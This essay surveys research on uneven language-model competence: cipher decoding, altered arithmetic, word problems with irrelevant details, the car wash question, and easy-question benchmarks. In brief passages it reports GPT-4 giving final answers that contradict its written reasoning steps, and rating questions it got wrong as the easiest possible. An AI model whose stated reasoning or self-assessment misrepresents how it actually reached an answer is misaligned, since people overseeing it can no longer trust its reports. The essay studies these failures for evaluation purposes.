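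With ciphers, the researchers could compare all 25 shifts. GPT-4 got 82 percent of messages right with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With a shift of 2 it got 2 percent, and it stayed below 3 percent on all the others. A person would not find a shift of 2 so much harder than both 1 and 3. How often each shift appears in C4 doesn't fully explain the scores either, since a shift of 13 was by far the most common but scored lower than 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more tutorials and fewer forum posts than C4. This is possible, but OpenAI has not published the training text, and the researchers suggested it after seeing the result.

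GPT-4's wrong answers also fit the Bayesian account. With a shift of 13, they were near misses, on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the right message. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some of the answers were famous quotations. For one message about a professor who had founded a newspaper, GPT-4 gave the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. If a model can barely determine which message fits the cipher text, its answer depends almost entirely on the prior, and "To be or not to be" is among the most probable long strings of English.

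Text probability affected accuracy even in counting. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more with how often the correct number appears in web text than with the length of the list, so it did better on lists of 100 words than on lists of 83.

#### Input against output

A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places can test whether the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, so any difference in accuracy must come from the text. The improbable string is the input when decoding and the output when encoding. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 51 percent at decoding and 21 percent at encoding, so it did worse when it had to produce the improbable string. Reversing a list is also its own inverse, and the corresponding scores were 97 and 86 percent.

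Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception, as predicted, was giving a person's birthday, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name. People have the same limitation, and few of us would know the birthday of an obscure Dutch public figure.

#### Other models, and the model's own opinion

McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 for the version published in the journal PNAS in October 2024. All five models were better at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters, and at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse. Other results were less consistent. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, though it was still most accurate at a shift of 13, and the probability of the answer had no significant effect on its accuracy at forming acronyms. Gemini 1.0 failed every cipher, so its cipher scores were uninformative.

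Asking a model what it finds hard may not reveal where it fails. McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from GPT-4 on counting, article swapping and a shift of 10, and after each one asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10. GPT-4 answered 1 every time. In one reply, it said that counting characters is straightforward for a computer program, which is true of conventional programs but not of GPT-4.

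### When the model writes out its steps

In most of these tests GPT-4 had to answer directly, whereas a person would work through a cipher on paper. The nearest equivalent is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tried this with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They used seven-letter strings that ranged from common words such as *mariner* to nonsense such as *xcbrouw*, and showed the models how to decode them one letter per line.

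GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers much better when it wrote out the steps. Without them it scored zero on most shifts, and with them it averaged 32 percent. Even then, the probability of the answer made a large difference. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 percent of the most probable strings and 26 percent of the least probable.

The results also showed something more like ordinary reasoning with slips. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered toward 25. This makes sense if the model can count in either direction, because moving 25 letters backward gives the same result as moving 1 forward. A shift of *n* then takes *n* or 26 − *n* steps per letter, whichever is smaller. A seven-letter word takes 28 steps with a shift of 4 and 84 with a shift of 12. If each step had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole word would come out right 0.99²⁸ ≈ 75 percent of the time for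 the first shift and 43 percent for the second. A shift of 13 takes the most steps, so it should have had the lowest accuracy. Instead accuracy jumped there, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to memorization.

Because the steps were visible, the researchers could also see where the prior affected the answer. A model might correctly decode *s*, *t*, *a*, *z* and then answer *stay*. The table shows how often this kind of error occurred in 100 attempts with a shift of 4.

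| | Probable strings | Improbable strings |
|---|---|---|
| All letters right, final answer right | 19 | 7 |
| All letters right, final answer wrong | 7 | 14 |
| Some letter wrong, final answer right | 34 | 1 |
| Some letter wrong, final answer wrong | 40 | 78 |

For the improbable strings, GPT-4's written steps contained the complete answer in 21 cases, but it gave a different final answer in 14 of them. For the probable strings, the same tendency to depart from its steps corrected its mistakes 34 times. Someone who tested it only on real words would overestimate its decoding ability and have no reason to suspect that its final answers did not come from the steps.

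When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem with numbers in place of letters, its accuracy was nearly perfect, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. The letter version also requires knowing each letter's place in the alphabet. In a further version, the prompt supplied those places and asked GPT-4 to convert the letters to numbers, shift them and convert them back. Accuracy was higher than with plain letters but still lower than on the pure number task, and it still peaked at a shift of 13. A person who could do the arithmetic and had the table of letters would have everything needed for any shift.

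Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models were neither just reciting nor applying a rule systematically. That seems right, and it makes "Can GPT-4 decode shift ciphers?" a poor question, since the answer depends on the shift, the word and the prompt.

### What changed with a reasoning model

The original researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within weeks of its preview release in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), they reasoned that training for reasoning should make the model better at such tasks, but that its earlier training on text should leave some of the effect of text probability on accuracy.

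On the rare variants, o1 did far better than earlier models. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4, and from first letters with 100 percent accuracy. Across five pairs of common and rare variants, it scored about as well on the rare ones as on the common ones. But the probability of the answer still affected its accuracy, which ranged from 47 percent on the least probable messages to 92 percent on the most probable when it decoded ciphers.

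Equal scores near 100 percent may only mean the test was too easy, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with *i*, so it had to compare later letters, and it did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse order. They also gave it ciphers with less probable messages, and it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

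The length of o1's reasoning gave a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the reasoning itself from users but reported its length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used more for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, and far more for second-letter than for first-letter acronyms. The other three pairs showed no such difference. Accuracy was practically the same for both kinds of acronym, so the scores alone would not have shown that o1 found one harder.

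The prediction for o1 was rather broad, since it allowed for both improvement and traces of the old pattern. But if o1 had decoded improbable messages as well as probable ones, that would have counted against the prediction.

### Newer models and code tools

Nobody appears to have published the full set of tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The newer results on ciphers each cover only part of the question.

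Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense words. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the real texts and 28 percent of the nonsense texts. With a shift of 6, it decoded 80 percent of the real texts and 40 percent of the nonsense texts. GPT-4o was also tested when it had to write out a table of which letter stands for which before answering. The tables were correct, but with a shift of 9 only 2 percent of its answers were correct, even for real words. This is similar to how the models that could define a rhyme scheme then broke it.

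Names may be a practical case of improbable output, since a reader who has decoded half of a surname can't guess the rest from context. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, one breakdown of the errors with a shift of 13 found that mistakes in names were the most common type, at 38 percent. This fits the theory, though the benchmark wasn't designed to test it.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports the highest recent scores. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4 percent of words across all 25 shifts at its highest effort setting, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4o. Rare shifts are therefore largely no longer a problem, at least for single words. But Chen and colleagues used only the most probable strings from the earlier study, so it is unclear whether o3-mini would do as well on less probable strings such as *xcbrouw*. Reasoning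 also closed most of the gap in a small letter-counting check in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), where the combined accuracy of six models rose from 80.3 to 99.3 percent.

A model that can run programs can avoid this problem. A few lines of Python will decode a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13, and *owl* as reliably as *own*, because the program's output doesn't depend on which words are likely. McCoy and colleagues mention that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks, but they tried it only informally and give no figures. They see this as support for their approach, since anyone who thinks about how Python works would expect it to do well here. The same model can therefore have two competence profiles, one with the tool and one without. Someone predicting what a chatbot will do with a list or a cipher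 has to know whether it will use the tool, not only whether it can decode.

### Does it follow that models should not be tested like people?

McCoy and colleagues conclude that we should not evaluate language models as if they were human, and should treat them as a distinct type of system. These two claims are not equally well supported.

The claim about testing is well supported. An examiner testing whether somebody had mastered a shift of 13 would collect ordinary sentences, and might make sure they included punctuation and letters near the end of the alphabet. Most examiners would not think to check whether the sentences were probable. GPT-4 would have scored about 51 percent on such a test, and the examiner would not have learned that it scored only 13 percent on shuffled words. This argument doesn't require data on how well people would do at the task.

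It is less certain whether models differ from people in these respects, because McCoy and colleagues did not give the tasks to human participants. They acknowledge this, and they point out that people also do better at tasks they have practiced and read probable sentences more easily. In an earlier study, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think that people decoding the message about the bridge might well write *own* for *owl* too, which is the error that best illustrates their theory.

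The conditions were not comparable either. GPT-4 mostly had to answer without writing out its steps, and very few people could decode a whole sentence in their heads, whatever the shift. A person with pencil and paper should be compared with a model that writes out its steps, and in that comparison the effects were smaller but still there.

Two results nevertheless look hard to reproduce in people. One is GPT-4's accuracy of 82, 2 and 76 percent on shifts of 1, 2 and 3. The other is that after decoding a nonsense string correctly, it gave a different answer two times out of three. A careless person might do this occasionally, and a cheap experiment with a few dozen volunteers would show how often.

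On some tasks, though, items that are hard for models also tend to be hard for people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 42 models with people on 433 items of everyday reasoning. People were right more often on items where the models more strongly favored the right answer. An increase of one standard deviation in the models' preference went with an increase of about 5 percentage points in human accuracy. This hardly changed after controlling for how common the wording was, so text frequency explains little of the relationship. "Distinct type of system" is therefore too broad if it means that human difficulty is no help in predicting model difficulty. How much it helps seems to depend on the task.

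The experiments also don't single out next-word prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favor high-probability text, and that any system that learns from statistics would do better on tasks that were common in its training. Whether or not next-word prediction is the cause, the advice for someone predicting what a model can do is to ask how common the task is in the training material and how likely the right answer is as a piece of text.

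This advice helps rank tasks by difficulty, but it can't be used to predict how well a model will do on any of them. In 2023, it correctly implied that second-letter acronyms would be harder than first-letter ones. GPT-4 got only 3 percent of the second-letter acronyms right, which might have suggested that models would continue to fail at them. A year later, o1 got nearly all of them right, after developers had added a new kind of training that a forecast based on text alone didn't account for.

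## Familiar problems with one detail changed

The same kind of test works on problems more familiar than decoding a shift of 12, such as ordinary sums, riddles and errands. Researchers take a problem that a model solves, change a detail that a person would easily adjust to, and see whether the model still solves it. If it doesn't, its success on the original was weaker evidence of ability than a person's success would have been.

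### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered eleven tasks in this way, including two-digit addition. We normally write numbers in base 10, where the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and there is no digit 9. The table shows the steps of 27 + 35 in both bases.

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 7 and 5 | Twelve, or one ten and 2 | Twelve, or one nine and 3 |
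| Write and carry | Write 2, carry 1 | Write 3, carry 1 |
| Add 2, 3 and the carried 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer | 62 | 63 |

Addition in base 9 works the same way as in base 10, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2 percent of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked it which number comes after, for example, 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). It got 90 percent of these questions right.

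Other tasks showed similar gaps. The last column gives GPT-4's score on a simple check of whether it had understood the change.

| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a program prints | Positions count from 0: 73.5% | From 1: 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Locate objects in a room | Usual compass directions: 98% | Turned by 90 degrees: 24% | 100% |
| Write code that draws an object | Upright: 86% | Upside down: 51% | 99% |
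| Find a guitar chord | Standard tuning: 42.5% | One string lowered: 25.8% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | True premises: 98.8% | False premises: 82.7% | 97.4% |

The altered versions may be harder, but practice explains the order of GPT-4's scores across these bases better than difficulty does. Wu and colleagues concede that nobody can match difficulty exactly, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But base 16 needs six extra symbols, and GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74 percent) than in base 11 (56.5 percent). It also did better in base 8 than in base 9. Text about bases 8 and 16 is more common because programmers use them.

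After sixteen worked examples, GPT-4 got 88.4 percent right in base 9, so its first score understated what it could do with a little help. The researchers did not test people. They expected that people might also do worse under time pressure but would manage with enough time to think and revise. That seems likely for base 9 and less likely for an unfamiliar guitar tuning.

On most tasks, models that did better on the usual version also did better on the altered one, so the usual scores were still somewhat informative. When predicting what a program prints, for example, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, which beat Claude, under both ways of counting. Addition was different because the usual version was too easy to reveal the differences between models. All three scored between 98 and 99 percent in base 10, but 38.6, 9.8 and 0.9 percent in base 9.

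### The smaller kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, into templates. They then generated 50 versions of each problem, with new names and numbers.

Many smaller models did worse on the new versions, but the best models' scores changed little. GPT-4o fell from 95.0 to 94.9 percent and o1-preview from 96.0 to 92.7. Chance could account for much of the second drop, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time has a standard error of about 2 percentage points on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results for changed numbers are not statistically significant under the test their critics prefer.

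A second experiment, in which the researchers added a statement that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer, produced much larger drops. The Yale Review's essay on jagged intelligence also uses the best-known example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

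| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. One of the stronger test problems supporting this gives today's prices for school supplies, adds that prices were 10 percent lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90, which is hard to justify on any reading of the problem.

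Another item asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, and the researchers marked this wrong. A person might well leave them out too, because there is no other obvious reason for the question to mention the donation. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics would not be confused by changed names, but they give no results from students on any of these problems.

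These models are all obsolete, and the kiwi problem has been public for two years. A current model that answers 190 may have been trained on text about the problem.

### Walking to the car wash

Altered riddles make it easier to see when a model might be reciting a solution. In the usual river puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds him and only one of them, without leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the cabbage. With the wolf and the cabbage removed, the farmer and the goat can cross in one trip, but someone reciting the usual solution would still row back and forth. Much of the evidence on such riddles is anecdotal. For example, Fair Observer's *Where Is the AGI in LLMs if They Cannot Cross the River?* (2025) describes one author's informal test of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on three versions of the puzzle. It reports that the models struggled to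 apply the rules consistently, but a test like this can't provide a failure rate.

A question that spread in February 2026 was tested much more systematically. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a February 15 post on the social network Mastodon, in which four chat assistants all recommended walking.

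Within days, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that sells access to models. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models gave the wrong answer, which was to walk. Over ten further tries, five models were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, while 33 were never right, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity's model Sonar was right on the first try, but its answer relied on the bizarre argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Its next ten answers contained the same argument but recommended walking.

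The wording around the question made a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a short prompt with a structured procedure for reasoning, correctly said to drive in all 100 verification trials. When the same procedure was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in 0 or 30 percent of trials, depending on the prompt.

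#### After the question became famous

Models kept failing after the problem was publicized. In one later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models chose walking, and in another Opper poll 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. The polls covered different sets of models, so they do not show a trend. Some right answers were also suspect. Opper records that Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, chose driving and then described the car wash test and the mistake models make on it.

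This makes the original question a poor test, because a model can now learn that "drive" is the answer. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by asking each question in two versions. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, walking is fine, so a model that has merely learned to say "drive" gets the second version wrong. They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions, with one small edit separating the two versions, and gave them to ten models in July 2026. Their score is

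S = P(demanding option, when needed) − P(demanding option, when not needed),

where the demanding option is the one that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. The table gives human raters and four of the models.

| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
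| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it applied requirements that were not there nearly twice as often as people did. Testing it only on questions like the original would not have revealed this. The models also still had trouble with questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. When the demanding option was needed, they chose it 73 percent of the time on these questions, compared with 92 to 100 percent on other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models said to drive in only 46 percent of tries on average.

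### Four explanations for the wrong answers

A model that subtracts the small kiwis or recommends walking to the car wash may be recalling the solution to a more familiar problem. It may have treated the detail as a mistake by the user, or as relevant because the user included it. The detail may also have distracted it, or the problem may just be hard. A single wrong answer is consistent with all of these explanations, but each suggests a different control.

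| Explanation | Control | If the explanation is right, errors should |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a familiar solution | Put the same logic into an unfamiliar story | Become rarer |
| Guess about what the user meant | Say that the wording is exact and some details may not matter | Become rarer |
| Distraction | Replace the tempting detail with a neutral one of similar length | Become rarer |
| Plain difficulty | Use an equally hard problem with no familiar version | Stay about as common |

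None of the experiments above used all four controls, but several are relevant to at least one. The base 16 result counts against difficulty as the explanation for the addition results, and difficulty is hardly a plausible explanation for the car wash result either.

Li and colleagues also added an irrelevant clause to their questions, such as a remark about the color of a couch's cover, and it made almost no difference to any of the ten models. Extra words alone were therefore not the problem, at least for these models and decisions. Unlike the couch cover, the small kiwis and the 50 meters each suggest something to do, such as subtracting or walking.

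To see how much the distance mattered, the researchers varied it from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. For each distance *d* they calculated

s(*d*) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model favors walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car as decisive, its car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the two scores fell with distance in much the same way:

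s(car wash, *d*) ≈ s(coffee shop, *d*) + δ.

Here δ is a roughly constant shift toward driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models still favored walking at short distances because the shift was too small to outweigh their preference for it, and they switched to driving only between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving at every distance because its preference for walking was weak. Its score for coffee 10 meters away was +0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 for walking. Adding its average shift of −2.5 gives −1.6, or about 5 to 1 for driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording and asked for reasons, the same model was right only once in ten tries.

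These curves look more like the result of a habit that usually works, with too weak a correction, than the recital of a stored answer. The models responded smoothly to distance, and the need for the car had some effect. A similar account fits the wrong answers in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). About 70 percent of them treated the question as only about distance, and about 10 percent acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

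It is harder to rule out that the models were guessing what the user meant. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that suggested a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time. The researchers had selected requests that fooled a model, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went ahead on 44 percent of all 1,145 requests.

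The researchers count such replies as failures. Some may be, but a person who gets an odd request from a customer might also mention the problem and then do the calculation, assuming the customer misspoke. When the researchers asked about the same facts without the task, the models could often supply them. But the researchers ran this check on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so the result is less informative than it sounds. A better control would be to tell the models that the request is meant literally.

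### Whether people make the same mistakes

The main reply to all these experiments is that people also reason worse when the content is unfamiliar or conflicts with what they believe. Psychologists call these *content effects*. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", because the conclusion is true, although it does not follow. (Replace roses with dogs and the gap is obvious.)

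Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and models on three kinds of logic problem in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Both tended to be more accurate when the content supported the correct inference. GPT-4's drop from 98.8 to 82.7 percent on false premises in the 2023 study is the same kind of effect. Worse performance on a strange version of a task therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's competence profile is unlike a person's.

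The two effects did not always have the same size or shape, however. One of the three problems was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people do badly on abstract versions and much better when the rule is about, say, who may drink alcohol. Lampinen and colleagues found that people did much worse than large models on this task and made different errors. So a human-like content effect on one task does not guarantee the same pattern on another.

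People have also been tested on the car wash question, and the results depend on who answers. Wunderlich used the data company Rapidata to ask 10,000 people, who saw two buttons and no other context. Of these, 71.5 percent chose to drive, so more than a quarter made a mistake that people supposedly don't make. The trained raters in Li and colleagues' study chose the demanding option in 96.5 percent of the cases where it was needed, but their score is inflated because their ratings also helped decide which questions stayed in the test.

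Even the hurried crowd did better than most of the 53 models. In the later test, the raters were more selective than nine of the ten models, and the best model roughly matched them. Many models therefore do differ from people, but the difference is one of degree and varies a lot from model to model. There is no human figure for comparison on base-9 addition or the kiwi problem.

### Small networks whose training data we know

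We can only guess which problems were common in a large model's training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data contained a million randomly scrambled boards, each followed by the moves a conventional program used to solve it, and the model learned to predict the next move.

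The model then solved 99.9 percent of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the moves the program would have made. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

The training data explain this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million training boards would probably include none. A test on 3,000 random boards has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any. The average score was therefore accurate for random boards but gave almost no information about easy ones.

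Every solution passes through a board that is one move from the end. The model made that last move correctly thousands of times when it had reached the position itself, but failed when it started there, although a person would treat the two cases as the same problem.

The small network in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, which had to predict the next board from sums and a remembered setting, failed in a comparable way. Its average error was below 0.0003 bits, yet on specially constructed sequences its probabilities were off by as much as 0.25. The next board is low, middle or high with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ when the setting is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The standard measure of the distance between these is half the sum of the differences, or ½ × (¼ + 0 + ¼) = ¼. So the worst errors were about as large as if the network had used the wrong setting.

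The constructed sequences included runs of up to eight middle boards, during which the network had to retain the setting. A run of eight occurs by chance once in 4⁸ = 65,536 times, so even a complete failure on such runs would barely affect the average. Lack of practice did not explain every failure, though, because some remained when the researchers supplied the exact sums.

Both networks are tiny, and Tsiokos, who ran the second study, says the findings have yet to be tested in larger systems. A large model's training data covers far more situations than these networks' did, and the model can write out its steps or run a program. Its developers can also add training examples of whatever it gets wrong. We therefore can't predict from these small networks which mistakes a current model will make, or how often.

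The point about averages still applies, because it is only arithmetic. A model can score high on a sample of common problems and fail every rare one, and the rare ones may be the easiest by human standards. The car wash question may be an example. People often write about whether a short distance is worth driving, but they have little reason to write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

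## Capable models that fail easy tasks

In the summer of 2024, users found that leading chatbots often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", usually answering two instead of three. The mistake became perhaps the best-known joke about AI, because the same chatbots could write working software and solve university-level mathematics problems. Unlike the car wash question, which contains a trap, counting the letters in a word doesn't seem tricky to a person.

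### Why "strawberry" was hard

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number on a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 pieces that often occur in text. Using tokens saves a lot of computation because a sentence contains far fewer tokens than letters.

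GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into *str*, *aw* and *berry* when the word opens a text, but treats it as a single token when it follows a space. Either way, the network receives numbers instead of letters, and nothing in the number for *berry* indicates that it contains two *r*s.

A model can still learn spelling from the dictionaries, spelling lessons and typing errors in its training text. But it has to learn the spelling of *berry* as a separate fact, much as people learn the capital of a country. To answer the question in one step, the model must know the number of *r*s in each token and add them up (1 + 0 + 2 = 3).

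Counting the letters in a word is much easier for a model if it first spells the word out with hyphens or spaces between the letters, because each letter then usually becomes its own token. Reasoning models can do this before they answer, which may be why reasoning removed nearly all the errors in the letter-counting check in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. A model that can run programs can count the letters with one line of code.

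Someone who had learned English entirely by ear would have a similar problem. They might guess that "strawberry" has two *r*s, and nobody would conclude that they were bad at mathematics. A proof depends on what its words and symbols mean and on which statements follow from which, and hardly ever on how often a letter occurs in a word. A model's miscount is therefore very weak evidence about its mathematical ability. It is better evidence that a model may give a wrong answer without showing doubt, whereas a person who had never seen the word written down would probably say so.

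### An exam made of easy questions

Tokenization can't explain why models miscounted the coffee mugs, because the mugs are in a picture. The mug question comes from Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. Its name refers to Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. To build it, Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit of models making elementary errors. They identified the narrow abilities involved, such as counting objects or naming colors, and wrote new questions for each. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

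The finished Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try (pass@1) or at least once in several tries (pass@4, for four tries). Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. A model passes a question under pass⁴ only if all four tries are right, and it passes a family under family pass⁴ only if it does this for all four prompts. If a model has the same chance *p* of being right on every try, and the tries are independent, then for a single question

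pass@4 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ and pass⁴ = *p*⁴,

and for a family of four questions

family pass⁴ = *p*¹⁶,

because there are four tries at each of four prompts. The middle column below works this out for *p* = 0.97, and the last column gives the results of the best five of the 18 models tested.

| Measure | If every try is 97% reliable | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one try (pass@1) | 97% | 96% to 98% |
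| Credit for at least one success (family pass@4) | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Right every time (family pass⁴) | 61% | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4 percent. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues picked as representative, the lowest score was 18.6 percent, but all 12 scored at least 98.5 percent when one success was enough. Most of these failures were therefore on families where the model could answer correctly.

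The top models averaged well above the 61 percent that independent errors would produce, which suggests that their errors cluster on particular families. Suppose that a model never errs on 85 percent of families and is right 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 97 percent, but it passes 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 85 percent of the families, close to the top models' average. A user would find this model completely dependable on most easy tasks and noticeably unreliable on a few, and could not tell which ones from the 97 percent average.

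Small error rates matter more in a long job. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with these single-try scores could fail most tasks that take many steps. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, its chance of completing 23 steps without an error is just under one half. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, so it is a rough guide to the risk, not a forecast for any particular job.

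#### Where the errors were

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). The exam contains a lot of pictures, though. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58 percent, so one would expect a majority of the errors there even if pictures were no harder than text. Per prompt, the models still made errors at least twice as often, roughly, on prompts with an image as on text alone:

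(73 ÷ 316) ÷ (27 ÷ 228) ≈ 2.

Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This fits the "strawberry" case, where a model could write out the letters and count them. A model that has misread a picture can keep reasoning about the wrong scene.

#### How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions

The best models' error rate of about 3 percent does not apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The five were two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite), two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers also required that people could solve the question without expert knowledge, that the failure was simple to explain, and that it had "shock value", meaning it looked absurd next to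 what the model could otherwise do.

An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose somebody writes 1,000 easy questions. Models get 980 of them wrong once in a thousand tries, and the other 20 wrong once in five tries. The average error rate is about 0.5 percent. Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail a question, so the filter keeps

- 980 × (1 − 0.999²⁰) ≈ 19 of the dependable questions, and
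- 20 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 20 of the shaky ones.

The error rate on the questions left after filtering is about 10 percent, or 20 times the rate in the original pool. The real effect was probably smaller, because the filter applied to the seed questions and the exam also tested newer models. But nobody can recover the error rate on ordinary easy questions from the published scores. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that an estimate of reliability is only as good as its inputs.

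The selection is reasonable for the exam's purpose, which is to find weak spots and track whether developers fix them. But it relies partly on the assumption of a human-like profile, since a failure shocks only someone who expected the model to succeed. The bar is also lower for people than for models. Kelly and colleagues aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, and a person who can name the colors on a neon sign might still slip once in 16 tries.

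### Whether any easy questions were safe

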